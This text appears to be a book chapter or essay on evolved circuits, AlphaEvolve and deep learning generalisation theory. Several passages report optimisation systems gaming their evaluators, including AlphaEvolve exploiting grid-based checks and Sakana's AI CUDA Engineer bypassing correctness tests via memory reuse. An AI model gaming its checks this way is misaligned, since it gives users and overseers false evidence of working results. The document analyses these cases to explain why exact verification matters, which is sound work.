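At about 31°C, the temperature at which it evolved, the circuit gave the right output for every tested frequency below 1.6 kHz or above 4.5 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts, and at 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes rose to 5 volts. The circuit's only measure of time was the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range that the population was exposed to during the search.

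He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The fitness of the best string fell by about 7%, but another string in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

More recent chips vary in the same way. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of the same model, at the same room temperature. Their frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Digital designers can ignore this variation if they follow the manufacturer's timing rules, because the manufacturer then guarantees that the chip will act like ideal logic. Thompson's search did not have to follow those rules, so his circuit lost that guarantee.

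Thompson tried to evolve a more robust circuit by continuing the search from the final population on five FPGAs, each held at the limits of a set of conditions that included temperature, supply voltage and the circuit's position on the chip. According to Gordon and Bentley, some robustness evolved in four of the five cases. They point out that success across the whole range was not guaranteed, because the search tried only some combinations of conditions.

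In another experiment on robustness, Thompson and Layzell gave the evolving circuits an optional 6 MHz clock signal, and the circuit that evolved used it. *Evolving Hardware* reports that a digital simulation of this circuit behaved exactly like the real one, although Thompson and Layzell had not required the design to follow digital rules. An engineer could therefore study it on a computer, which had been impossible with the first circuit. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson (1999) still thought that useful, radically unconventional circuits were "in sight". But the manufacturer soon stopped making the chip, and competing manufacturers kept the format of their chips' settings secret, so for many years researchers could not repeat such experiments on ordinary FPGAs.

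### High scores for the wrong thing

A genetic algorithm improves the score, which may not measure what its user had in mind. Thompson met this problem early on because his equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. A circuit that just connected its input to its output therefore got a small positive score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. He had to add two correction factors to the scoring formula so that these circuits would score zero.

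Researchers at Bell Labs tried to evolve circuits that oscillate at a chosen frequency. The evolved circuits ran at a multiple of that frequency, but *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that they satisfied the test by aliasing. Aliasing makes a fast oscillation look like a slow one when an instrument samples it too rarely. For example, an instrument that takes 1,000 readings a second gets the same readings from a 1,100 Hz wave as from a 100 Hz wave.

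Whitley and colleagues had a similar experience with an evaluator that counted how often the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second. The winning circuit held a high voltage and dipped at irregular intervals, so the count was correct even though the output was nothing like a regular pulse. In repeated measurements, the frequency missed the target by as much as 100 Hz.

Some evolved circuits have relied on conditions outside the chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution* takes its name from a circuit that was meant to generate its own oscillation but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. It would have stopped working if those computers had been switched off. The paper presents this freedom to exploit the surroundings as an advantage for evolving new sensors, and it is one if the signal will still be present when the device is used.

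Software can have the same problem. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty code, once had to fix a sorting routine using a test that checked only whether the output was in order. It produced a routine that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. A reader can immediately see what is wrong with this repair, whereas the Bell Labs researchers had to examine the signal to see what their circuits were doing.

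### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve also evolves code, but a language model makes the changes. Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *AlphaEvolve*. It works as follows:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a separate program that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its store of earlier programs, together with a few others for inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
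3. A language model replies with edits to the parent, each consisting of a passage of the existing code and a replacement for it. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a more powerful one that made fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator, often starting with easy tests so that hopeless programs drop out cheaply.
5. It stores the new program with its score and starts again. The store holds several partly separate populations and keeps some programs because they are different, which helps to stop copies of one early success from crowding out everything else.

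Random changes to code usually break it. A language model's edits run much more often, and they can draw on techniques from the papers and programs in its training data. This makes the search more powerful but leaves it with even less theory than an ordinary genetic algorithm. The proofs about OneMax depend on knowing that each bit flips with probability 1/n, but nobody can write down the probability that Gemini will suggest a particular edit. The evidence that the loop works comes from experiments. When Novikov and colleagues removed evolution, or left the background information out of the prompts, the results on two test problems got worse.

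### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids of 16 numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries may be complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49.

These methods save multiplications by multiplying sums of entries and then combining the products. In Strassen's method, for matrices with entries a and b, two of the seven products are

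M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Adding them gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top right entry of the answer. Checking the whole method means doing the same for the other three entries.

The 4×4 method can be checked in the same way. It is a list of 48 products and a recipe for combining them into 16 entries. For each entry, one expands the products and confirms that the right terms appear once and all the others cancel. The 16 entries have 4,096 coefficients in total, and each must be exactly 0 or 1. The method uses only whole numbers, halves and their imaginary counterparts, so the check has no rounding error. A laptop can finish it in well under a second.

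The exact check covers every pair of matrices, and its result holds even if the search was badly designed or merely lucky. No theory of evolutionary search guaranteed that AlphaEvolve would find this method, or anything at all, but someone who wants to use the method can rely on the check.

It doesn't, however, show that the method is the best possible, and nobody has proved that 47 multiplications would be too few. Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes, and AlphaEvolve beat the best known method in 14, matched it in 38 and fell short in two.

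The practical gain from using 48 multiplications is modest. Because the entries can themselves be matrices, the method can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, this takes about 255 million multiplications, against 282 million with Strassen's method. Abraham Waksman had published a 4×4 method with 46 multiplications in 1970, but it requires ab = ba, which is generally false for matrices, so it can't be applied repeatedly. A few weeks after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that needs no complex numbers.

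### Sixty-seven problems

AlphaEvolve also improved a bound on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians knew an arrangement of 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. The arrangement is a list of points with whole-number coordinates. Anyone can confirm it by checking that no two points are closer together than the furthest point is from the centre, which takes 175,528 comparisons of whole numbers.

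Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then tried the system on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It rediscovered the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. But an improvement may not be close to the best possible. On a problem about how far a set's differences can outnumber its sums, AlphaEvolve had raised the record for an exponent from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Within weeks, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.1730 with his own construction.

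The four mathematicians also found that the system often exploited loopholes in their evaluators. A loophole commonly arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it is −1 halfway between them. A finer grid makes such loopholes harder to exploit but doesn't eliminate them. A safe evaluator has to use exact arithmetic or calculate a bound that covers the gaps between points, as interval arithmetic does.

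Exact checking can be slow, and a search needs many evaluations. In 2025, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to look for structures that could be used to prove certain problems hard to approximate. They also had it evolve an evaluator up to 10,000 times faster than the original, then confirmed the final structures with the slower, simpler original. Because of this final check, a mistake in the fast evaluator could not have led to a false theorem, though it could have wasted their time.

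In 2026 the same three researchers reported improved bounds for five Ramsey numbers. They proved one of these bounds by giving a network of 60 points in which no three points are all linked to each other and no 13 points are entirely without links between them. There are about five trillion ways to choose 13 points out of 60, but a program checking the network can skip most of them, because it can abandon a group as soon as it contains one link.

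Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) changed the search in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They kept training the language model while it worked on a problem, so that its later suggestions built on its earlier successes. On a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, they lowered the best known upper bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. The bound comes from an explicit function, so a reader can check it without knowing anything about the training.

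### Where there is no exact check

A small digital circuit can be checked exactly by trying every input. A circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers has 64 possible inputs. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson, who evolved such multipliers while testing them on only some of the 64. The resulting circuits failed on other inputs, even when the researchers drew a new random selection in every generation. A perfect score on all 64 would have proved that a circuit was correct. A circuit with 80 inputs has 2⁸⁰ input combinations, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 38 billion years. Formal verification can sometimes settle such cases without trying each input, but it needs an accurate description of the circuit, and Thompson had none for his.

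Programs that run on graphics chips are often too large to test completely, and their speed has to be measured. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that used language models to write such programs, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Anyone could read the programs' code, but the company had relied on their evaluation scores. Users soon found that some of the programs were not faster at all. Sakana then acknowledged that a flaw in the evaluation code, involving the reuse of memory, had let some programs bypass the check for correct answers.

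AlphaEvolve's most valuable practical result is a rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed records of past workloads, and the engineers tested the rule on more recent records before putting it into use. They preferred it to a neural network partly because it is a short formula that they can read and debug. The engineers can tell from the formula which job it will place on which machine, but nobody can check exactly how much computing capacity it saves, because that also depends on which jobs people submit.

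## The networks that memorised random labels: why classical theory did not explain deep learning

AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to computers, but nobody has found one for recognising a dog in a photograph, so engineers train networks with millions of weights for tasks like that. By the early 1990s, theorists had proved that suitable weights exist for almost any task, and that finding them can take too long to be practical. They also knew that a network chosen from a small enough set of possible networks will do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. In 2016 a simple experiment showed that these results did not explain why large networks recognise images they have never seen.

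### Good weights exist

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one middle layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N).

Here x is the list of inputs, and each term in the sum is one unit with its own weights y and threshold θ. α is the weight on the unit's output, and σ is a continuous function that goes from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance, some sum of this kind matches the function to within that tolerance at every input. Mathematicians call this universal approximation.

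The case of a single input shows why. The unit σ(1000(x − 0.3)) rises sharply from 0 to 1 near x = 0.3. Subtracting a second unit that rises at 0.4 leaves a block of height 1 between 0.3 and 0.4. A row of such blocks, each with its own height, makes a staircase that follows any continuous curve, more closely as the steps get narrower.

Cybenko proved the theorem for several inputs by contradiction. He assumed that the sums could not approach some function and showed that this was impossible, which proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show what they are. Other mathematicians found constructive proofs, but the theorem also assumes an unlimited number of units. A grid with ten steps along each of ten inputs has ten billion cells.

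Hornik (1991) showed that any continuous, bounded, nonconstant function can replace the S-shaped one. In 1992 Li-Xin Wang and Bart Kosko proved similar theorems for fuzzy systems, and mathematicians had long known that sums of sines and cosines have the same property. Universal approximation is therefore no reason to expect a neural network to do better than these other methods.

### Finding them can be hard

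Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that even a tiny network can be hard to train. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The task is to decide whether any weights reproduce a given list of examples.

They proved the result by turning another hard problem into a training problem. Suppose persons 1 and 2 form one committee, and persons 2 and 3 form another. The problem is to split the three people into two teams so that no committee falls entirely within one team. Each person becomes a training example with the answer "no" (100, 010 and 001), and each committee becomes an example with the answer "yes" (110 and 011). The string 000 is also a "yes".

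Putting persons 1 and 3 in one team and person 2 in the other solves the problem and gives the weights. The first middle unit accepts a string if −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ is above −½, so it rejects 100 and 001. The second accepts a string if 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ is above −½, so it rejects 010. Both units accept the two committees because, for each team, both committees have a member outside it, whose weight of 3 outweighs the −1. The output unit outputs "yes" when both middle units accept.

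The translation also works in reverse, so any weights that fit the examples give a valid split. Blum and Rivest ensured this by adding three inputs and six examples that rule out other uses of the output unit. A method that always trained this network quickly would therefore always find a valid split quickly, even though 100 people can be divided into teams in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Finding a valid split is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and such a method would provide fast methods for all other NP-complete problems.

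Later work extended the result to some continuous units, which are closer to those used in practice. DasGupta (1995) proved it for one three-unit network of this kind, though training is fast if the number of inputs is fixed. DasGupta (1994) noted that the problem is trivial for some S-shaped functions. Abrahamsen and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, showed that the general problem is probably harder than NP-complete problems.

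These results concern the worst case, and they don't rule out a network that is easier to train on the same examples. Blum and Rivest described a three-unit network that is hard to train but can be replaced by a single unit if that unit also receives the product of every pair of inputs. The single unit has more weights, but finding them takes a reasonable amount of time.

With enough weights, the difficulty disappears. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave a recipe for a network with 2n + d weights that reproduces any answers to n different examples with d inputs each. It first reduces each example to a single number. Suppose those numbers are 1, 2 and 3, and the required answers are 0, 1 and 0. The network computes

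w₁max(x − 0.5, 0) + w₂max(x − 1.5, 0) + w₃max(x − 2.5, 0).

At x = 1 only the first term counts, so w₁ must be 0. At x = 2 the second term must equal 1, so w₂ is 2. At x = 3 the second term equals 3, so w₃ must be −6 to cancel it. Weights can be found in the same way for any other labels.

This is a solution formula for fitting the training data, which neural networks are supposed to lack. A useful network also has to give the right answers for new images, and the formula is little use for that because the single number can be almost the same for a dog and a lorry.

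### A bound on the error for new data

Statisticians had a standard way to guarantee this. Suppose that training picks one network from a list of M possible networks after seeing n examples. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where the true error is the proportion of mistakes on new data from the same source. The examples must be independent of one another.

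For a single network chosen in advance, the chance that its error on n randomly drawn training examples understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training uses those same examples to choose among M networks, so the guarantee has to hold for all M at once. The chance that the training error understates the true error by more than ε for at least one of them is at most M times e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ, the accepted chance of failure, and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

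With 1,000 possible networks, 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the true error is at most 2.2 percentage points above the training error. One network that Zhang and colleagues trained had 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images. If each weight takes up 32 bits, M is 2 to the power of about 53 million, and the formula limits the true error to 1,900%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error can exceed 100%.

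Two finer measures are based on what the networks can fit rather than how many networks there are. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the networks can reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no labels. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best-matching network can agree, on average, with labels assigned by coin toss, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for a perfect match. A low value of either guarantees that the training error is a good guide to the true error. Large networks have many weights, but researchers could still hope that in practice they could fit only sensible data.

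### Fifty thousand random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a lorry, and trained standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

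The researchers expected training on random labels to fail or slow down a great deal, since there was no pattern to learn, but it took only slightly longer than training on the true labels. The table gives the error rates without any of the usual precautions against overfitting.

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
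| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Plain network with three middle layers, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.47 | 40.20 | 4.80 | 99.89 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image. When trained on random labels, every network did about as badly in testing as random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes and 99.9% of the time with 1,000. But the small Inception had memorised all 50,000 training labels. It still did so when the researchers shuffled the pixels or replaced the photographs with random noise. When they randomised only some of the labels, the network fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the proportion of wrong labels.

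The precautions, known as regularisation, were the usual explanation for why large networks did not overfit. They include weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. Random cropping and weight decay did reduce the small Inception's test error, from 14.25% to 10.95%. On ImageNet, the full set of precautions cut the error from 40.20% to 22.16%, and data augmentation alone cut it to 27.05%.

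But the networks worked fairly well without regularisation, and regularisation did not usually stop them from memorising. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still learned 91% of its random labels. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the choice of network mattered more than regularisation. The plain network had slightly more weights than the small Inception, and neither made any training errors, but the plain network's test error was more than three times as high.

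A bound that depends only on what a network can fit is the same for true labels as for random ones. With random labels, the small Inception had no training errors and a test error of 90%, so a valid bound on the gap between training and test error must be at least about 90 points. The same bound applies with true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks because they can fit almost any random labels. Another kind of bound depends on how much a training method's result changes when one example changes. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the usual version of this measure does not depend on the labels either, so it has the same problem.

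The classical bounds remain correct, since an upper bound of 90% on the error still holds when the actual error is 14%. The experiment shows that networks' ability to generalise must depend on something besides limited capacity, such as the data or the particular weights that training finds. It doesn't show that networks memorise when the labels make sense.

### The alchemy dispute

A year later, Benjamin Recht, one of the five researchers behind the random-label experiment, shared a prize with Ali Rahimi of Google for a paper they had written a decade earlier. In his acceptance speech at the NIPS conference in December 2017, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers relied on tricks that worked but that nobody properly understood.

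Yann LeCun of Facebook called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He compared criticising researchers for not yet having a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because the networks lacked convergence guarantees, even though they worked. They turned instead to convex methods they could prove things about, which he likened to looking for lost car keys under a street light because that is where the light is.

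The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* agreed that alchemical methods were important and asked for simple experiments and theorems that would help newcomers. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. The random-label experiment is a good example of what they wanted, because it changes one thing and anyone can understand the result.

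They also said that researchers adjust the design of their networks until gradient descent can train them, so a method that reduces the training error faster may produce a network with a higher test error. A separate theory of training would miss this problem. One of Rahimi's examples of unstable training was weaker evidence because it turned out to be a software bug, in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero.

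LeCun's examples are a good argument for using methods before anyone understands them, but they don't show how far to trust such methods. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a teacher of cryptography, compares early cryptography to alchemy too. Users of early ciphers often believed a cipher was secure until someone broke it. The alchemy label was still in use in 2024, when Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University gave a conference talk called *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

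### Why extra weights can help

Training doesn't pick at random among the weights that fit the data, which partly explains the random-label results. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (−15, 10) and (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) can only add multiples of the inputs (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares.

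Zhang and colleagues showed that the same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than examples. They classified handwritten digits with this kind of solution and got a test error of 1.2% without any regularisation. When they processed the images first, the error fell to 0.6% but the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, so small weights are not a reliable sign of a good model.

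The preference for small weights also helps to explain double descent. As many models gain parameters, their test error falls, rises as they start to fit noise, and then falls again as they grow beyond the size needed to fit every training example. The textbook view includes only the first fall and the rise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, credits Belkin and colleagues with introducing the effect to modern machine learning in 2019, but traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

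A simplified version of one of Wilson's examples shows the peak and the second fall. A model estimates a quantity from measurements, each equal to the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. There is one training item, with a true value of 1. A model with no weights always answers 0. If the model has one weight and the training item happens to measure 0.1, the only weight that fits is 10. The model then estimates 15 for another item that has a true value of 1 but measures 1.5.

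With 100 measurements and 100 weights, there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the weight over all the measurements. Its estimate for the second item will be about 0.5, which is too low but better than 0 and far better than 15. The worst case is in the middle, where the model has just enough weights to fit the data and only one perfect fit exists.

Fitting noise exactly can also do surprisingly little harm, a phenomenon researchers call benign overfitting. Wilson gives the example of a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power. The polynomial relies almost entirely on the lower powers when the data follow a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise by using the higher ones. He also reports that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, behaves like Zhang and colleagues' networks on CIFAR-10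 with partly random labels.

It is less clear how much of this depends on gradient descent. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until the network fitted the training data. Networks found this way generalised about as well as trained ones. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so most search methods will find them. However, guessing weights is impractical for large networks, so the comparison can be made only on small problems.

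### Counting bits instead of weights

A change to the classical bound can turn this preference for simplicity into a guarantee. Before seeing the data, assign every possible network a probability P, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Then allow each network a share Pδ of the total chance of failure, instead of the same share for all of them. The same reasoning as before gives

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

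If all M networks have the same probability, this is the old bound. But one can give higher probabilities to networks with short descriptions. For a network that compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P) is then at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. To calculate the bound, one trains the network, compresses it, measures the training error of the compressed version, and puts the file size into the formula.

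If a network trained on 50,000 images can be compressed to 1,000 bytes, its true error is at most 24 points above its training error. This bound depends on how far the network can be compressed, not on its number of weights. A network that reproduces random labels cannot be compressed that far, because it has to contain the labels, and recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. For a file of that size the bound is over 107%, so it gives no guarantee, which is correct for a network that learned nothing useful.

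PAC-Bayes bounds save further bits by considering a range of networks instead of a single one. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, there is no need to specify exactly which one training produced. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used such a bound in 2022 to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. With the simpler formula, a network without any training errors would have to fit into about 500 bytes to get a bound that low.

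An engineer who only wants a guarantee can get one more easily from the 10,000 test images. If nobody used them to choose the network, the test involves only one candidate, so M in the classical formula is 1. The small Inception's test error of 14.25% then guarantees a true error of at most 15.5%, with 95% confidence. The compression bound is more useful as an explanation, because it connects the network's success to a property of the network itself. Both guarantees cover only the average error on new images from the same source, not the result for any particular image.

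The bounds needed further work before they could apply to language models, because the words in a text depend on one another and the penalty for a very surprising word has no upper limit. According to Wilson, researchers have adapted the bounds to handle both problems and obtained non-vacuous results for models with billions of weights. The newer bounds get tighter as models get larger, and Wilson considers them consistent with scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size. The bounds limit a model's average loss in predicting text like its training data, so a model could meet them and still answer questions wrongly.

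### Whether the theory was there all along

Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Zhang and colleagues had argued in a 2021 update that a good measure of generalisation must distinguish between natural and random labels. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds do this, and Wilson complains that the update gave PAC-Bayes only one sentence. The general theory behind these bounds is decades old, and simple linear models also show double descent and benign overfitting.

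Wilson is right that the framework existed, but most of the calculations came later. The earliest non-vacuous bound he cites for a neural network is from 2017, after the random-label experiment. Before that, researchers could say that a large network would generalise if it was simple enough in the right sense, but they could not show that the networks in use were. Wilson also has a stake in the argument, because he co-wrote several of the papers he relies on.

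Other theorists still see a gap. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes PAC-Bayes as one of the most promising tools for analysing deep learning, but calls generalisation a central challenge. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) argues that PAC-Bayes bounds do not directly capture how the network's design, the training method and the data affect one another.

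The bounds hold however the network was trained, so this criticism doesn't refute them. But they start from a network that has already been trained and compressed, so an engineer can't use them to predict before training that the small Inception will make less than a third as many mistakes as a plain network of similar size. Wilson accepts much of this. He calls it an open question why larger networks tend more strongly towards compressible solutions, and says researchers are only beginning to understand how size affects this tendency. He also thinks neural networks really are unusual in how well they learn their own measures of similarity, which can place two photographs of faces turned at the same angle close together even if their pixels differ.

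Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning to emerge. They want it to describe the whole course of training and predict typical results accurately, even if that means giving up guarantees for the worst case. Some of their evidence comes from simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly.

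## Deep linear and infinitely wide networks: where learning can be solved exactly

An ordinary network's output depends nonlinearly on its inputs, because each unit applies a nonlinear function, and on its weights, because the weights in one layer multiply those in the next. Nobody has a general solution for training a network with both kinds of nonlinearity. But if theorists remove either kind, they can write a formula for the whole course of training.

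### One pattern at a time

A deep linear network is a neural network with the nonlinear function removed from every unit. The smallest one multiplies its input by w and then by v, as in the earlier example with the error (vw − 1)². Extra layers don't let a linear network compute anything new, because multiplying by several matrices is the same as multiplying once by their product. For instance, it can't learn to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise, because if it outputs 1 for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), it must output 2 for (1, 1). Training is still nonconvex, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes these networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

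Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a linear network with one middle layer, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. They first used singular value decomposition to split the task into separate patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a strength s.

Suppose the input (1, 0) should produce the output (2.5, 1.5), and (0, 1) should produce (1.5, 2.5). This task has two patterns. The first captures what the examples have in common, which is that raising both inputs together raises both outputs together, with a strength of 4. The second captures how they differ, which is that raising one input and lowering the other does the same to the corresponding outputs, with a strength of 1.

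The solution rests on some strong assumptions. The inputs must be uncorrelated and equally variable, and the learning rate must be so small that training is effectively continuous. The starting weights must already line up with the patterns, and each pattern must start with the same strength in both layers. The patterns then develop independently. Each has one weight a leading into the middle layer and one weight b leading out of it, and these change at the rates

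τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

Here t counts passes through the training data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The product u = ab is the strength that the network has learned so far. Since a and b are equal, the two equations combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

To solve this, move everything that contains u to one side and split 1/(u(s − u)) into (1/s)(1/u + 1/(s − u)). Integrating from a starting strength u₀ gives the time needed to reach any strength u:

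t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

Rearranging this gives the learning curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the strong pattern is half learned at t = ln(3,999)/8, or about 1.04, and the weak one at t = ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. If the learning rate is 0.001, τ is 1,000 and these times become roughly 1,040 and 3,450 passes through the data.

| Time | Strong pattern (target 4) | Weak pattern (target 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
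|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | (0.03, 0.03) |
| 1.04 | 2.03 | 0.008 | (1.02, 1.01) |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | (2.03, 1.97) |
| 3.45 | 4.00 | 0.50 | (2.25, 1.75) |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | (2.50, 1.50) |

At time 2 the network gives almost the same answer for both inputs, because it has learned what they share and hardly anything about how they differ. The error levels off for a while and then falls again.

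The stages come from depth. While both weights are small, each changes at a rate proportional to the other, so a pattern grows exponentially from almost nothing, and a pattern four times as strong grows four times as fast. With only one layer of weights, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every pattern would start growing at once and be half learned at t = ln 2, or 0.69, whatever its strength. Smaller starting weights spread the stages further apart. With u₀ at a millionth, the patterns are half learned at t = 1.90 and t = 6.91.

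Psychologists had observed that children similarly learn broad distinctions before finer ones, and had long modeled this with nonlinear networks. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks reproduce much of this pattern qualitatively.

The formula doesn't provide a shortcut for training, because lining up the starting weights requires the singular value decomposition, which already gives the final answer. Its value depends on whether it also describes networks that start from ordinary random weights. Saxe and colleagues tested this on 32 items with 1,000 features each, arranged like the branches of a family tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula closely, with some delay because the patterns competed. A nonlinear network also learned in similar stages, but Saxe and colleagues warned that the similarity probably depended on the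 task.

They also extended the analysis to many layers. If each layer's starting weights form a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates its input without stretching it, the delay caused by depth stays finite however many layers there are. The usual random weights don't have this property. The result was useful to people training real networks, even though it came from a model that can only represent linear functions.

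### Many small changes

The other simplification keeps the nonlinear function but treats the output as a linear function of the weights. For weights θ close to their starting values θ₀, calculus gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. Any smooth network obeys this for a short time. In a very wide network, one with many units in each layer, it can stay accurate until training ends.

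A small example shows why. A network has n middle units, each with an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v, and no nonlinear function. Its output is the sum of the products vw, times the input, divided by √n. Every w starts at 1, and half of the v's start at 1 and half at −1, so the output starts at 0. The target is an output of 1 for an input of 1. Moving one weight changes the output by 1/√n times the size of the move, but there are 2n weights to move, so each has to move by only about 1/(2√n). That is about 0.25 with four units and 0.005 with 10,000.

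Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, turned this into a theory of training. Gradient descent on the squared error, in very small steps, moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −η Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

where the sum runs over the training examples xⱼ and their targets yⱼ. Multiplying both sides by ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the output for any input x changes:

df(x)/dt = −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

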